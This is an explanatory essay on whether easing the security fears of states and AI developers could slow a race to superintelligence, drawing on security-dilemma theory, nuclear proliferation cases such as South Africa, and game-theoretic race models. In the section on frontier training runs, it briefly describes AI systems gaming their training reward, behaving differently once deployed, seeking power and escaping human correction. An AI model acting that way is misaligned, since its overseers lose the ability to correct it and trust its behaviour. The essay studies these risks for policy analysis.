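# Can addressing the security motives of states and developers halt or slow a race to build dangerous AI?

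## Security motives, races and frontier training runs

A security motive is the wish to build a capability because a rival has it, or may get it first and use it against you. Governments have long given this reason for their nuclear weapons, and both governments and companies now give it for advanced artificial intelligence. If fear of a rival keeps a programme going, then easing or removing that fear might slow or stop the programme. Governments have tried this many times with nuclear weapons, through treaties, alliances, payments and threats, but they have barely started with AI. Whether it could work for AI depends partly on the technology and partly on the older questions of why rivals arm against each other and how often fear is the true reason.

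### Arms races and the security dilemma

An arms race is a competition in which two or more parties build up weapons, each largely in response to what the others have built or may soon build. It can happen without an aggressor. *Idealist Internationalism and the Security Dilemma* (Herz, 1950) describes groups that live side by side with no authority above them. Each worries about attack and gathers power to protect itself. That makes the others less secure, so they prepare for the worst too, and the cycle repeats. Herz called this the security dilemma. The standard analysis is *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* (Jervis, 1978), which uses the British Navy as one of its examples. Britain needed a fleet large enough to keep its shipping lanes open, but a fleet of that size could also raid the coasts and cut off the trade of any other seafaring state, whatever Britain intended.

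According to Jervis, the strongest force in the security dilemma is the harm a state would suffer if it held back while its rival went ahead. A state that could survive a rival's cheating can wait and see rather than treat every ambiguous sign as a threat, but a state that one surprise could destroy can't safely do so. American officials and scientists argued over this when they debated the hydrogen bomb. Opponents of a crash programme thought the United States would be safe enough even if the Soviet Union took the lead. The advocates replied, "If we let the Russians get the super first, catastrophe becomes all but certain." Much of the present dispute about AI is also about how much harm losing the lead would do.

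The dilemma's severity depends on whether offence or defence has the advantage, and on whether anyone can tell offensive weapons and postures from defensive ones. Offence has the advantage when destroying the other side's army and taking its land is easier than protecting one's own.

The first variable governs how strongly each side must react. Where defending takes less force than attacking, a state can restore its safety by adding less than its rival added, the rival then responds with even less, and the build-up tapers off. Suppose each side adds half as much force as its rival just added. If the first addition is 10 units, the next are 5, 2.5 and so on, and the two sides together never add more than 20. If each side must instead add 20% more than its rival just did, the additions keep growing until money runs out, war breaks out or the sides reach an agreement.

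Being able to tell offence from defence helps even more, and Jervis thought it came close to abolishing the security dilemma. A state can buy only fortifications to show its neighbours that it is not preparing to invade them, and they have warning if it starts buying the means of attack. Offensive weapons also become an obvious thing for negotiators to ban. But the line between offence and defence is often hard to find. Delegates at the interwar disarmament conferences spent much of their time looking for it, and tanks can be used both to lead an invasion and to cut one off. Combining the two variables gives four situations.

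| | Offence has the advantage | Defence has the advantage |
|---|---|---|
| Offence and defence look alike | Doubly dangerous: arms races are likely, and so are first strikes in a crisis | The dilemma exists, but rivals may find compatible ways to be secure |
| Observers can tell them apart | No dilemma, though aggression is possible; states get warning of it | Doubly stable |

Europe before 1914 comes near the top left. Nobody can defend against nuclear weapons, but as long as each side can retaliate after a first strike, attacking makes no sense, so the effect resembles that of a strong defence.

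Proving that one's own motives are peaceful remains hard. Montgomery (2006), in *Breaking out of the Security Dilemma*, points out that where defence is strong, every state has reason to buy defensive arms, so only a large concession reveals anything about a state's aims. He argues that states can show their motives without endangering themselves only when others can tell offence from defence and neither offence nor defence has the advantage. The rival may also not be acting out of fear. Jervis warned that people alert to the security dilemma tend to mistake an aggressor for a state nervously defending what it has, as the British did with Hitler. Even a contented state cannot bind its next leader. This is one form of what political scientists call a commitment problem, in which a bargain is hard to strike because one side may gain by breaking it later and the other knows this.

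### Why states build the bomb

Addressing security fears can halt or slow a race only if those fears are causing it. In the 1990s, most American policymakers and scholars assumed that states built nuclear weapons out of fear. Sagan (1996) challenged this assumption in *Why Do States Build Nuclear Weapons?* with three competing explanations, which he loosely called models.

In the security model, states build nuclear weapons when they face a serious military threat that they cannot meet in another way. When one state builds a bomb, others feel threatened and build their own, so weapons spread in a chain. States hold back when the threat fades or when a nuclear-armed ally promises to retaliate on their behalf. In the domestic politics model, the pressure to build comes from laboratory scientists who want funds and interesting work, branches of the armed forces, and politicians looking for votes.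 Foreign threats give these groups a chance to promote weapons programmes, which become "solutions looking for a problem". In the norms model, the bomb is a symbol of what a modern or great state should have, like a national airline. Giving it up can also be symbolic, once respectable states are expected not to have it.

India is Sagan's main case for domestic politics as a reason states build nuclear weapons. China tested a bomb in 1964, two years after defeating India in a border war, but India took ten years to follow, much longer than fear of China would predict. When Indira Gandhi approved a test in 1974, she consulted only a handful of advisers and scientists, and her defence minister learned of the final decision about ten days before the explosion. Her public support, then very low, rose by a third within a month. Sagan's case for norms is France. It first decided to pursue a weapon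 in 1954 and 1955, before the Suez crisis, which is usually considered the turning point. West Germany, Italy and several other countries faced the same Soviet threat but did not build a bomb.

These cases are stronger evidence against the simple story about fear than for the alternatives. Sagan admits that there is no firm evidence of why Gandhi said yes. He also grants that the security model fits the largest number of decisions to build nuclear weapons, including those of the United States, the Soviet Union, China, Israel and Pakistan. So fear seems to be the most common cause, but it isn't safe to assume it in any given case.

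His complaint about the evidence deserves as much attention as the models. The case for security explanations relies on the statements of leaders, who have an interest in presenting their choices as service to the nation. It also relies on timing, because scholars start from a decision to build or to stop and work backwards to the change in threat that "must" have produced it. AI calls for the same caution, since a ministry or company that says it must build because a rival will has an interest in saying so whether or not it is true. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, note that much of the American lobbying about a race with China comes from the technology industry. In line with the domestic politics model, they liken it to past cases in which groups with a stake in competitive policies exaggerated foreign threats.

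Each model also suggests a different remedy. If security is the cause, the important remedies are alliance promises and a treaty that lets neighbours abstain together, with warning if one of them attempts a breakout, meaning a secret or sudden return to forbidden work. If domestic politics is the cause, outsiders do better to strengthen the programme's domestic opponents, for example by deducting the programme's estimated cost from loans or by finding its scientists other research. If prestige is the cause, abstention has to bring prestige. Sagan suggested permanent seats on the UN Security Council for Japan, Germany and India on condition that they stay non-nuclear. Some of these remedies conflict. An American threat to use nuclear weapons first in defence of an ally may reassure the ally while confirming for everyone else that great powers rely on such weapons.

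### Five ways to act on the motive

Where fear does drive a programme, other governments have five ways to act on it.

- They can reduce the threat itself. When South Africa's president explained in 1993 why his country had scrapped its bombs, he cited a ceasefire in Angola, Namibia's independence and the end of the Cold War.
- They can give a security guarantee, a promise to defend the state if someone attacks it. The United States has given one to its NATO allies.
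- They can give a security assurance, a promise not to attack or threaten the state, or to respect its borders, with no duty to defend it. The pledge of nuclear powers not to use their weapons against states that have none is of this kind.
- They can offer an inducement, such as aid, trade, technology or relief from sanctions. The United States paid to help move and destroy the Soviet warheads that Ukraine inherited.
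- They can coerce, by sanctions, threats or force. Western governments also let Ukraine know that keeping the warheads would cost it dearly in economic terms.

Only threat reduction, guarantees and assurances address fear directly. Payments and sanctions change the incentives to pursue a programme without reducing the fear, and threats of force may increase it. Writers often use "guarantee" and "assurance" interchangeably, but they mean different things. Sagan himself refers to American "security guarantees" to Ukraine, although no one promised to fight for it.

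Security assurances and guarantees both have known weaknesses. Under the security model, assurances help only for a while, because rivals go on suspecting each other. A guarantee depends on the guarantor's willingness to suffer for it. Charles de Gaulle raised this problem in 1959 when he asked Dwight Eisenhower whether future American presidents would risk the destruction of American cities to keep Paris free. A country well behind the leaders in AI could perhaps rely on one of them for protection, but the United States and China have no stronger power to protect them.

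Governments tend to use several of these tools at once, as with Ukraine, which appears twice in the list. This makes it hard to tell afterwards which of them worked.

### Frontier training runs and their dangers

A frontier training run is the nearest counterpart in AI to a weapons programme. It produces a model meant to match or exceed the most capable models in existence. During training, specialised chips process enormous quantities of text and other data, and later large numbers of tasks with scored results, while software gradually adjusts the model's internal numbers until it performs well. For at least a decade, as Rendall and colleagues describe, developers have been able to steadily improve performance by using more data and computing power. Building the best model therefore tends to require a great many chips. The chips, the data centres that house them and the electricity they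 consume are usually called compute.

Compute makes a training run visible because it is much harder to hide than an algorithm, which fits on a memory stick. A run needs tens of thousands of chips, housed in large buildings that take many months to build and need cooling, grid connections and as much power as a sizeable town. A large share of the world's advanced chips also comes from one place, Taiwan. A rival can therefore see that the capacity for a run exists. It is harder to tell what the chips are doing, since the same ones can train a new model or serve customers with an old one, and harder still to judge how capable the result will be. Rendall and colleagues say that AI cannot be counted as planes and missiles can, and that assessments of its capabilities are imprecise. They also expect better algorithms, in the long run, to let people build extremely capable systems on widely available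 hardware. Rivals could then no longer detect such work by looking for large data centres.

A training run is dangerous because of what the finished model might do, or might let someone else do. One danger is that people could lose control of the model. Trainers reward a proxy for what they want, and capable systems often find unintended ways to earn the reward. Good behaviour in training also does not reveal the goals behind it, so a system may act differently once it is in use. If such a system became a superintelligence, meaning AI that greatly exceeds human ability in almost every field, people might be unable to correct it. The likelihood of this is disputed. In a 2023 survey that Rendall and colleagues cite, 40 per cent of AI researchers put the chance of power-seeking AI, superintelligent or otherwise, by 2043 at 50 per cent or more.

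Another danger is misuse: a state or a small group might use AI to invent biological weapons, or a government might use it to make its rule permanent. But the biggest part of the security motive is the fear that a rival will gain a decisive military advantage. Some analysts fear that superintelligence could remove a rival's ability to strike back, either by finding its submarines and mobile missile launchers or by building a missile defence that stops every missile. The political scientist James Fearon doubts this because he thinks countermeasures would defeat even a superintelligence. Others expect espionage to erase any lead before it matters. If the doubters are right, a state that falls behind still has the margin of time that, according to Jervis, lets states risk restraint. Even a mistaken fear would have some of the same effects as a sound one, and Rendall and colleagues warn that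 it could make states quicker to attack in a crisis.

AI belongs in the top row of the table above. A model that finds software flaws so that engineers can repair them also finds flaws an attacker can exploit, and an outside observer cannot tell from the chips which purpose is intended. Nobody yet knows which column AI belongs in, though the people most worried about it would put it on the left.

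The older theory does not fit a race to superintelligence in one respect. A state that won a nuclear race was safer afterwards, at least for a while, but a state that wins a race to superintelligence and then loses control of it gains nothing, and its rivals suffer too. No government has an interest in another government losing control, so rivals have a reason for restraint that they lacked over the bomb. That reason may not be enough. Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, quoted by Rendall and colleagues, suggest that officials could accept a double-digit risk of losing control if the alternative were to lag behind a rival. The least cautious developer may also determine the outcome for everyone, since one reckless training run is enough to cause the catastrophe.

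### The developer's version of the motive

Companies that train frontier models often have a security motive of their own. They reason that someone will build the technology, that their competitors are less careful, and that the world is therefore safer if they get there first. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made the national version of this case in 2024. He argued that a healthy American lead would leave room to give up part of it for extra safety work at the critical moment. A company can make the same argument about its lead over competitors.

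A state fears that a rival will attack or dominate it, while a developer fears that a competitor will release something disastrous, and also fears losing customers, investors and staff. Promises of protection or non-aggression therefore do nothing to reassure a developer. It would need good evidence that its competitors are observing the same limits. Even that might not satisfy a developer convinced that its own judgement is superior, and every developer can sincerely believe this at the same time.

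Companies in the same country have one advantage over states, because their government could stop all of them on the same day. Herz found that nations have no such higher authority above them. Rendall and colleagues similarly argue that regulation can sometimes halt a race to the bottom on safety within a state, but has much more trouble beyond its borders. So national law offers a remedy to a developer that fears only its domestic competitors. Once the feared competitor is foreign, the company's motive becomes the same as the state's, and officials can cite that competitor as a reason not to regulate.

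Wanting to be first for safety's sake and wanting to be first for profit usually lead to the same conduct. Outsiders can tell which motive is stronger only when the two conflict, such as over a costly pause.

### What the different kinds of evidence can settle

Nobody has yet tested whether relieving these fears would slow the training of dangerous AI, so the evidence is indirect and comes from several kinds of research. Researchers can use formal models to work out when rivals who fear each other would still choose restraint, given assumptions about their payoffs and what they know. Histories of nuclear reversal, meaning a state's decision to stop a weapons programme or give up weapons it holds, can establish whether governments stopped once a threat eased or they received a promise, and whether the promise lasted. Arms control between the United States and the Soviet Union helps answer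 the narrower question of what two rivals of comparable power will accept from each other. Researchers can use cross-national statistics to check whether the famous cases are typical, and survey experiments to test whether a guarantee changes opinions when nothing else varies.

For AI, the best evidence of whether fear motivates governments and developers is how they behave. Technical work on verification, the means by which each party checks that the others are keeping an agreement, helps show whether a party could detect another's breakout from the agreement in time to respond. Comparing the terms of proposed agreements with the fears that governments and developers report can show whether any proposal offers what the frightened parties would need.

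## Game-theoretic models of restraint between rivals

Herz and Jervis described the security dilemma in words. Game theorists put the same problem into a table, which shows the payoffs to two rivals for each combination of choices when each has two possible actions. They then look for Nash equilibria, outcomes in which neither side could do better by changing only its own choice. The two games that matter most for arms races are the trust game and the prisoner's dilemma. A state that is sure its rival has stopped will also stop in the trust game, but will still race in the prisoner's dilemma.

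### The prisoner's dilemma and the trust game

In the prisoner's dilemma, the police question two partners in crime separately. Each does better by betraying the other, whatever the other does, yet both would be better off if both kept quiet than if both betrayed each other. Researchers at the RAND Corporation, an American research organisation, developed the puzzle in the 1950s, according to RAND's newsletter *The Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (2025).

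An arms race can have the same structure. *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, a 2026 post on the forum LessWrong, uses nuclear weapons as an example. Suppose that building a bomb costs 1 and that a state which has it alone can take 2 from its rival. If neither builds, both get 0. If only one builds, it gains 1 and its rival loses 2. If both build, neither can take anything and each loses 1. A state therefore does better by building whether its rival holds back (gaining 1 instead of 0) or builds (losing 1 instead of 2). Game theorists call such an action dominant. Both states build, though both would have preferred that neither did.

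In the trust game, or stag hunt, two hunters can catch a stag together, or either can catch a hare alone. A hunter who waits for the stag while the other chases a hare goes hungry, so each wants to wait only if the other will. The game has two stable outcomes, both waiting for the stag or both chasing hares, and both hunters prefer the stag. The LessWrong post classifies the use of nuclear weapons, as opposed to their construction, as a trust game. When each side can retaliate, attacking a peaceful rival only brings ruin. But a state that is certain of being attacked would rather strike too, because it might destroy some of the missiles aimed at it.

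If a state becomes completely sure that its rival will hold back, it will hold back too in the trust game, because it prefers mutual restraint, but in the prisoner's dilemma it will race, because a rival that has stopped is easy to beat. Reassurance alone can therefore end a race only in the trust game. In a prisoner's dilemma, somebody has to change the payoffs, for instance by punishing a lone racer or making defeat less harmful. Repetition can also help, since each side can answer cheating in one round by racing in the next, but a race for a decisive advantage may last only one round.

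Public arguments often blur the two games, which differ in whether a government would still race if it knew that the other side had stopped. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) reports that after a 2025 call to prohibit superintelligence, the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, objected that stopping alone would "hand an enormous advantage to China". That may well be true, but stopping alone is the worst outcome for a government in both games, so the objection doesn't show which one the rivals are in.

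### A worked example

In a simplified example made for this text, two states each choose to race or to pause. Pausing means waiting until development is safe, so one state still wins even if both pause. A safe win is worth 1 and a safe loss is worth L. If either state races, there is a 15% risk of a catastrophe that inflicts harm C on each state. A state that races alone always wins. If both race or both pause, each has an even chance of winning.

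| | Rival pauses | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| **You pause** | (1 + L)/2 | 0.85L − 0.15C |
| **You race** | 0.85 − 0.15C | 0.85(1 + L)/2 − 0.15C |

If the rival pauses, pausing is the best reply when

(1 + L)/2 > 0.85 − 0.15C

which rearranges to

C > (0.35 − L/2) / 0.15

If losing is worth nothing (L = 0), C must exceed 0.35/0.15, or about 2.33, meaning that the catastrophe must be more than 2.33 times as bad as a safe win is good. If L = 0.3, C must exceed only 0.20/0.15, or about 1.33.

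If the rival races, racing is better than pausing by

0.85(1 + L)/2 − 0.85L = 0.85(1 − L)/2

The severity of the catastrophe does not affect the difference, because the rival's racing exposes both states to catastrophe whether or not the other state races. The difference is 0.425 when L = 0 and about 0.30 when L = 0.3. Both are positive, so mutual racing is stable at either value of L, however severe the catastrophe.

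Suppose a catastrophe lowers a state's payoff by 2. If L = 0, a state facing a paused rival gets 0.50 by pausing and 0.55 by racing, so it races, and the game is a prisoner's dilemma. If L = 0.3, it gets 0.65 by pausing and 0.55 by racing, so it pauses, and the game is a trust game. Raising L makes defeat easier to bear, which is enough to give reassurance a chance of working, even though the technology is just as dangerous and the rival is no more honest.

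The harm of defeat also determines how much reassurance a state needs. Suppose C is 3, which makes this a trust game at either value of L. With L = 0, pausing gains a state 0.1 if the rival also pauses and loses it 0.425 if the rival races, so the state should pause only if it is more than 81% sure that its rival will pause. With L = 0.3, it needs to be only 54% sure. Easing a security motive can therefore mean convincing a state that its rival will hold back, which is the main aim of security assurances, or reducing what the state would suffer if the rival raced, which a credible guarantee of protection would do.

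### Four strategic worlds

Roussel and colleagues built a similar but fuller model. Their May 2026 paper is a preprint that has not been peer reviewed, and two of its seven authors are affiliated with the Future of Life Institute, which published the 2025 call for a prohibition. The model has four variables and two states, a front-runner and a laggard.

- The capability gap is the front-runner's lead, which combines computing power, research progress and national wealth.
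- The winner's advantage, W, runs from 0 to 1. The loser of a safe race gets 1 − W, which is L in the example above.
- The cost of uncontrolled superintelligence, C, is relative to a safe win worth 1. It falls on both states and can be greater than 1.
- Technological uncertainty, σ, determines how reliably a lead or a burst of speed turns into victory.

Racing carries a 15% risk of catastrophe, as in the simpler example, but a lone racer no longer wins for certain. Racing against a paused rival multiplies a state's odds of winning by e^(0.15/σ). If the two states are otherwise equal, the lone racer wins about 82% of the time when σ is 0.1 and about 68% of the time when σ is 0.2. A state that pauses while its rival races therefore keeps some chance of winning safely. If the catastrophe is bad enough, that chance is worth more than joining the race, so pausing can be the best reply even to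 a racing rival, which cannot happen in the simpler example.

Depending on the variables, the two states find themselves in one of four situations, which the paper calls worlds.

| World | Stable outcome | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Safe Harmony | Both pause | Catastrophe would cost so much that racing is not worth it |
| Trust | Both pause, or both race | Each would pause if it were sure of the other |
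| Subversion | Front-runner pauses, laggard races | The laggard sees a chance to overtake a careful leader |
| Preemption | Both race | Each fears the other's victory more than catastrophe |

The paper's formulas show how the boundaries move. For two equally capable states, they produce the following thresholds for C.

| Winner's advantage | Uncertainty | Pausing is the best reply to a pause above | Pausing is the best reply even to racing above |
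|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | 1.59 | 8.86 |
| 0.7 | 0.1 | 0.81 | 5.91 |
| 1 | 0.2 | 0.76 | 2.16 |

Both states race below the lower threshold and pause above the higher one. The Trust world lies between the two. Cutting the winner's advantage from 1 to 0.7 roughly halves the cost at which a mutual pause becomes stable, and doubling the uncertainty has a similar effect.

Roussel and colleagues describe uncertainty (σ) as doubt about whether and how anyone can build superintelligence. But in their equations the two states' chances of winning always add up to 1, so one of them always builds it. This makes σ closer to a measure of luck. The more luck decides the race, the less a state gains by cutting corners. The equations do not cover the different case of a government that doubts whether superintelligence is possible at all.

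A capability gap makes the front-runner more willing to pause and the laggard less willing. Suppose the winner takes everything, σ is 0.1 and the gap is 0.2, which gives the front-runner an 88% chance of winning if both states make the same choice. Once C exceeds about 1.35, the front-runner pauses regardless of what the laggard does. But the laggard keeps racing against a paused front-runner until C reaches about 3.56. Between those values, the two states are in the Subversion world, and for part of that range two equal states could have kept a mutual pause.

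Reassuring the laggard would achieve nothing in that world, since it is racing because the leader has stopped. Making defeat less bad for it would help. With a winner's advantage of 0.7, the laggard becomes willing to pause at about 2.19 instead of 3.56. The leader could offer protection or a share in the benefits, which the laggard might accept if it could believe the promise.

### What rivals know about each other

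This work builds on *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), which models several teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has an ability drawn at random between 0 and a maximum μ, and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. The team with the highest ability minus safety wins, and its AI then causes a disaster with a probability of 1 minus the team's safety level. The enmity between teams, e, ranges from 0, where a team does not mind who wins, to 1, where it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

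When no team knows anyone's ability, including its own, a team that lowers its safety level s by a tiny amount ε raises its chance of winning by ε/μ. Winning instead of losing is worth s × e. The team also adds a risk of ε in the cases where it would have won anyway, which have probability 1/n for n equal teams. Setting the gain equal to the loss gives s = μ/(en), up to a maximum of 1. Safety therefore falls with more teams or more enmity, and rises with μ, which is high when ability counts for more than risk-taking.

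Armstrong and colleagues then let the teams learn more. For two teams and μ = 2, their formulas give these risks of disaster.

| What teams know | Full enmity (e = 1) | Half enmity (e = 0.5) |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's ability | 0% | 0% |
| Only their own ability | 33% | 19% |
| Everyone's ability | 42% | 23% |

Information raises the risk because teams can use it to judge when a gamble would help them win. A team that knows it is weak has little hope of winning safely. When teams know everyone's ability, the leader cuts its precautions if another team is close behind, which will often happen over many races. In this model, it is always safest for teams to know no one's ability, including their own. But knowing everyone's ability can be safer than knowing only one's own when enmity is low and risk-taking strongly affects who wins. Enmity makes a large difference to the risk in both cases,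 and Armstrong and colleagues suggest reducing it by building trust, sharing discoveries or merging projects.

Roussel and colleagues cite *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2024) alongside *Racing to the Precipice* for the finding that the temptation to cut corners peaks when rivals are neck and neck. In *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (2025), Abraham, Kavner and Moon cite the 2024 paper as work on how changes in what rivals know can promote cooperation.

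In *Racing to the Precipice*, knowing how capable a rival is adds to the danger, and the teams have no option of agreeing to pause. In the trust game, rivals need to know more about each other, but what helps is knowing whether a rival has stopped. The two models therefore conflict less than they seem to. An inspector who could confirm that a data centre was not training a new model, without learning how good the owner's existing models were, would provide only the helpful kind of knowledge. Real inspections might well reveal both. Armstrong and colleagues also concede that keeping capabilities secret can hinder the trust an agreement requires.

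### Whether racing is dominant

Some people think no amount of reassurance would help. The commentator Hunter Ash, whose argument the LessWrong post tries to refute, wrote in 2026, "Winner takes all, and there is no pause button." Aschenbrenner's case for an American lead supports a similar conclusion. If superintelligence gives its owner dominance over every other state, then a state would rather get it first than at the same time as a rival, and would find getting it second intolerable.

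Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, accept those premises but draw a different conclusion. They assume that superintelligence would bring a decisive military advantage and that governments know this and care above all about survival. A rival would then see any superintelligence project as a threat to its existence and might attack before the project was finished, even at the risk of a wider war. A technology that could defeat a superpower's army could also defeat the state that built it, if that state lost control. Gaining a decisive advantage would also require capabilities to improve extremely fast, which is when losing control is most likely. And whoever controlled the system could overpower their own country's institutions, including the democratic ones that an American project would claim to defend.

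A lone racer faces all of these dangers too, so Katzke and Futerman conclude that a state would rather not race if it believed its rival would not. They therefore class the race as a trust game, which they call a trust dilemma. In their illustration, mutual restraint is worth 10 to each state, racing alone 2, racing together 1 and holding back alone 0. With those payoffs, a state should hold back if it thinks there is more than a one in nine chance that its rival will do the same. For this reason, they argue that verification could be good enough even if it were far from perfect.

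The one-in-nine figure depends on valuing mutual restraint at 10. If mutual restraint were worth 3, the same calculation would require even odds, and if it were worth less than 2, racing would be dominant. Katzke and Futerman themselves describe a case in which a government would build. The United States sees a 10% chance of losing control of its own system but a 20% chance that China will build one if the United States does not, and it regards Chinese dominance as no better than losing control. It therefore builds, although it knows that everyone might die. Reassurance would change that decision, but only if it lowered the 20% estimate far enough.

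Aschenbrenner's argument for a healthy lead contains a better reply to *The Manhattan Trap*, since it implies that a lone racer would run a lower risk of catastrophe than two close rivals. If the lone racer's risk in the worked example is 5% instead of 15%, with L = 0, pausing is the best reply to a pause only if C exceeds 9, not 2.33, so the game is much more likely to be a prisoner's dilemma. Rendall and colleagues doubt that a lead would reduce the risk this much. They point out that Aschenbrenner seems to assume that China would not start a preventive war while it still could, and that Washington could then intimidate or disarm China without unacceptable losses. He also assumes that an American government with such a lead would care enough about safety to use the lead to improve it.

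The modellers disagree less than their papers' titles suggest. Abraham and colleagues model two countries that each choose between a baseline and an accelerated path to artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can replace human thinking in most economic and military tasks. If the benefits of being first exceed the perceived risks of acceleration, both countries tend to accelerate. If the perceived risks are greater, they may still accelerate, but cooperation becomes more stable. Despite its title, *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* reaches a compatible result, since its race is a prisoner's dilemma when the risk of catastrophe is low and a trust game when it is high. Root (2026), in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, likewise finds that cumulative risks such as misuse and loss of control could create conditions for cooperation. The modellers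 differ in how dangerous they think the technology is and how much they think the winner would gain.

### Doubts about a decisive advantage

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, question how much the winner of a race would gain. Progress may be continuous, whereas advocates of racing tend to imagine a level of capability that gives its owner control over everyone below it. An AI thirty steps along might then dominate one that is fifteen steps along but not one that is twenty-nine steps along, so the winner would need a long lead to control its rivals.

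A long lead may be hard to get and to keep. If returns to computing power and data diminish, followers can catch up more easily than leaders can advance. Followers can also train their own systems on the leader's outputs, or steal the model itself. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum report that AI companies were generally thought to be at level two or three on a five-level scale of security, where only level five would stop the best-resourced state attackers. A desperate rival might also sabotage the leader. Even a superior model might not quickly add to military strength, which also depends on large numbers of weapons and the factories to make them.

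They acknowledge that these arguments are not conclusive. AI that improves AI could create a large lead very quickly. They reply that such speed would also make the leader more likely to lose control, in which case no state would have the advantage. Better security could also prevent theft. If they are right about the lead, the effect on the worked example is the same as raising L, because a state loses much less by coming second to a winner that cannot dominate it.

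Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum present their argument as a series of changes to a payoff table, in which only the order of the numbers is supposed to matter.

| | Both hold back | Race alone | Both race | Hold back alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The case for racing | 3 | 4 | 2 | 0 |
| After counting the dangers of a race | 3 | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| After doubting the decisive advantage | 3 | 3 | 1 | 0 |

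Making mutual racing look worse, as in the middle row, doesn't change anyone's choice, because racing is still the best reply whether the rival races or holds back. In the last row, racing alone is worth the same as mutual restraint, and Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum conclude that racing is no longer dominant. But racing is still weakly dominant, because it is never worse than holding back and is better if the rival races, so a state with any doubt that its rival will hold back would race.

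Their case therefore depends on two arguments that are not in the table. One is that cooperation brings benefits of its own, such as joint safety research. Even a small addition to the value of mutual restraint would turn the last row into a trust game. The other is that when one state races, its rival becomes more likely to race, whereas in the table the rival's choice is fixed. They do not say what a state should do if it is certain that its rival will race regardless, because they consider that certainty unrealistic.

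### Where the payoffs come from

The modellers assume these payoffs, which nobody has measured, and small changes in the assumptions can change the answer. Roussel and colleagues chose their 15% risk with the help of surveys of AI researchers. In one survey, between 38% and 51% of respondents saw at least a 10% chance of outcomes as bad as human extinction. These surveys summarize opinion, and Roussel and colleagues note that such studies face serious uncertainty. In the worked example with L = 0, reducing the risk from 15% to 5% raises the threshold for C from 2.33 to 9, while increasing the risk to 30% lowers the threshold to 0.67.

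The result depends just as much on what a pause means. In the worked example and in the model of Roussel and colleagues, a pause preserves the prize, since one side eventually wins safely. In *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, a mutual pause means that nobody builds superintelligence, an outcome worth 0 to both sides. Racing against a paused rival at a 15% risk is then worth 0.85 − 0.15C, so pausing is better only if C exceeds 5.67. This condition does not include the value of losing, so making defeat less harmful cannot turn a prisoner's dilemma into a trust game. It would only reduce the confidence a state needs in its rival when the game is already a trust game. If the post's assumption is right, easing the fear of defeat can do much less than the worked example suggests.

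A leader's payoffs may also differ from the country's. Roussel and colleagues treat each country as a single rational player, but they note that an American administration facing an election every four years may put short-term gains ahead of the country's long-term interest. A reader of the LessWrong post suggested that a leader who expects superintelligence to cure ageing might see racing as the difference between dying and living almost indefinitely, and might accept a risk that would be foolish for the country. Most of the models also leave out how long a pause could last and whether the loser of a race would still build its own superintelligence.

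Even correct payoffs would not be enough to predict what governments will do, because they act on what they believe. Roussel and colleagues argue that the perceived cost of losing control is rising, and they cite open letters, opinion polls and new government AI safety institutes. These are signs of concern, but they do not show that any government rates the cost above the threshold at which it would prefer a mutual pause. Both governments would have to do so for a pause to hold. If only one does, the other will race even when it is sure of its rival's restraint, and the first may then race in reply.

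## Nuclear programmes that ended when threats eased or an ally gave protection

Payoff tables can show when a frightened government should stop, but the best evidence on whether such governments do stop comes from states that worked towards nuclear weapons and then gave up. South Africa built six bombs and took them apart after a settlement with its regional enemies. Argentina and Brazil opened restricted nuclear sites and agreed to inspect each other. South Korea and Taiwan started weapons programmes because they doubted American protection, and Washington used promises and threats to make them stop. All these governments appear to have given up the bomb once they felt safe enough without it, though each case has a rival explanation in which safety matters less.

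### South Africa

South Africa's white minority government feared being attacked with no ally to help it. When Portugal gave up Angola and Mozambique in 1975, Marxist movements took power in both. South African troops fought in Angola for about eight months but failed to keep the Marxist movement there from power, as it had the support of Cuban soldiers and Soviet arms. The Cuban force eventually reached 50,000. Other countries were restricting arms sales to South Africa because of apartheid, its system of racial rule. Monteiro and Debs (2014), in *The Strategic Logic of Nuclear Proliferation*, count Angola as South Africa's main adversary, because Cuba and the Soviet Union had no other foothold in the region.

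This threat may not have started the programme. Stumpf (1995), who ran the state corporation that enriched the uranium, says the official aim until about 1977 was to develop explosives for civil engineering. De Klerk (1993), in *Speech by South African President F.W. De Klerk to a Joint Session*, dates the decision to build a deterrent to 1974. A 1983 American intelligence report, quoted in the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *South Africa’s Nuclear Weapons Program*, dates it to 1973. The Cuban build-up began in 1975, so if the decision was made in 1973 or 1974, the build-up strengthened a decision the government had already made.

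South Africa's government adopted a three-stage nuclear strategy in April 1978. At first it would neither confirm nor deny that it had a bomb. If an attack threatened, it would secretly tell the United States or other powers, in the hope that they would step in. If they did not, it would announce the bomb or test one underground. It never went beyond the first stage. South Africa thus wanted the bomb largely to pressure the great powers into giving it the protection that American allies had by treaty.

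South Africa planned to build seven nuclear bombs and completed six. According to NTI, an American nuclear security organisation, each contained 55 kg of highly enriched uranium and had the explosive power of 10,000 to 18,000 tonnes of TNT, roughly that of the Hiroshima bomb.

On 22 December 1988, South Africa, Angola and Cuba signed an agreement at the United Nations. South Africa accepted independence for Namibia, which it had ruled since the First World War, and Cuba agreed to withdraw its troops from Angola. The threat to South Africa shrank after the agreement, and shrank further as the Soviet bloc broke up in 1989. The agreement did not cover South Africa's nuclear bombs, which were still secret, and nobody paid the country to give them up or promised to defend it afterwards.

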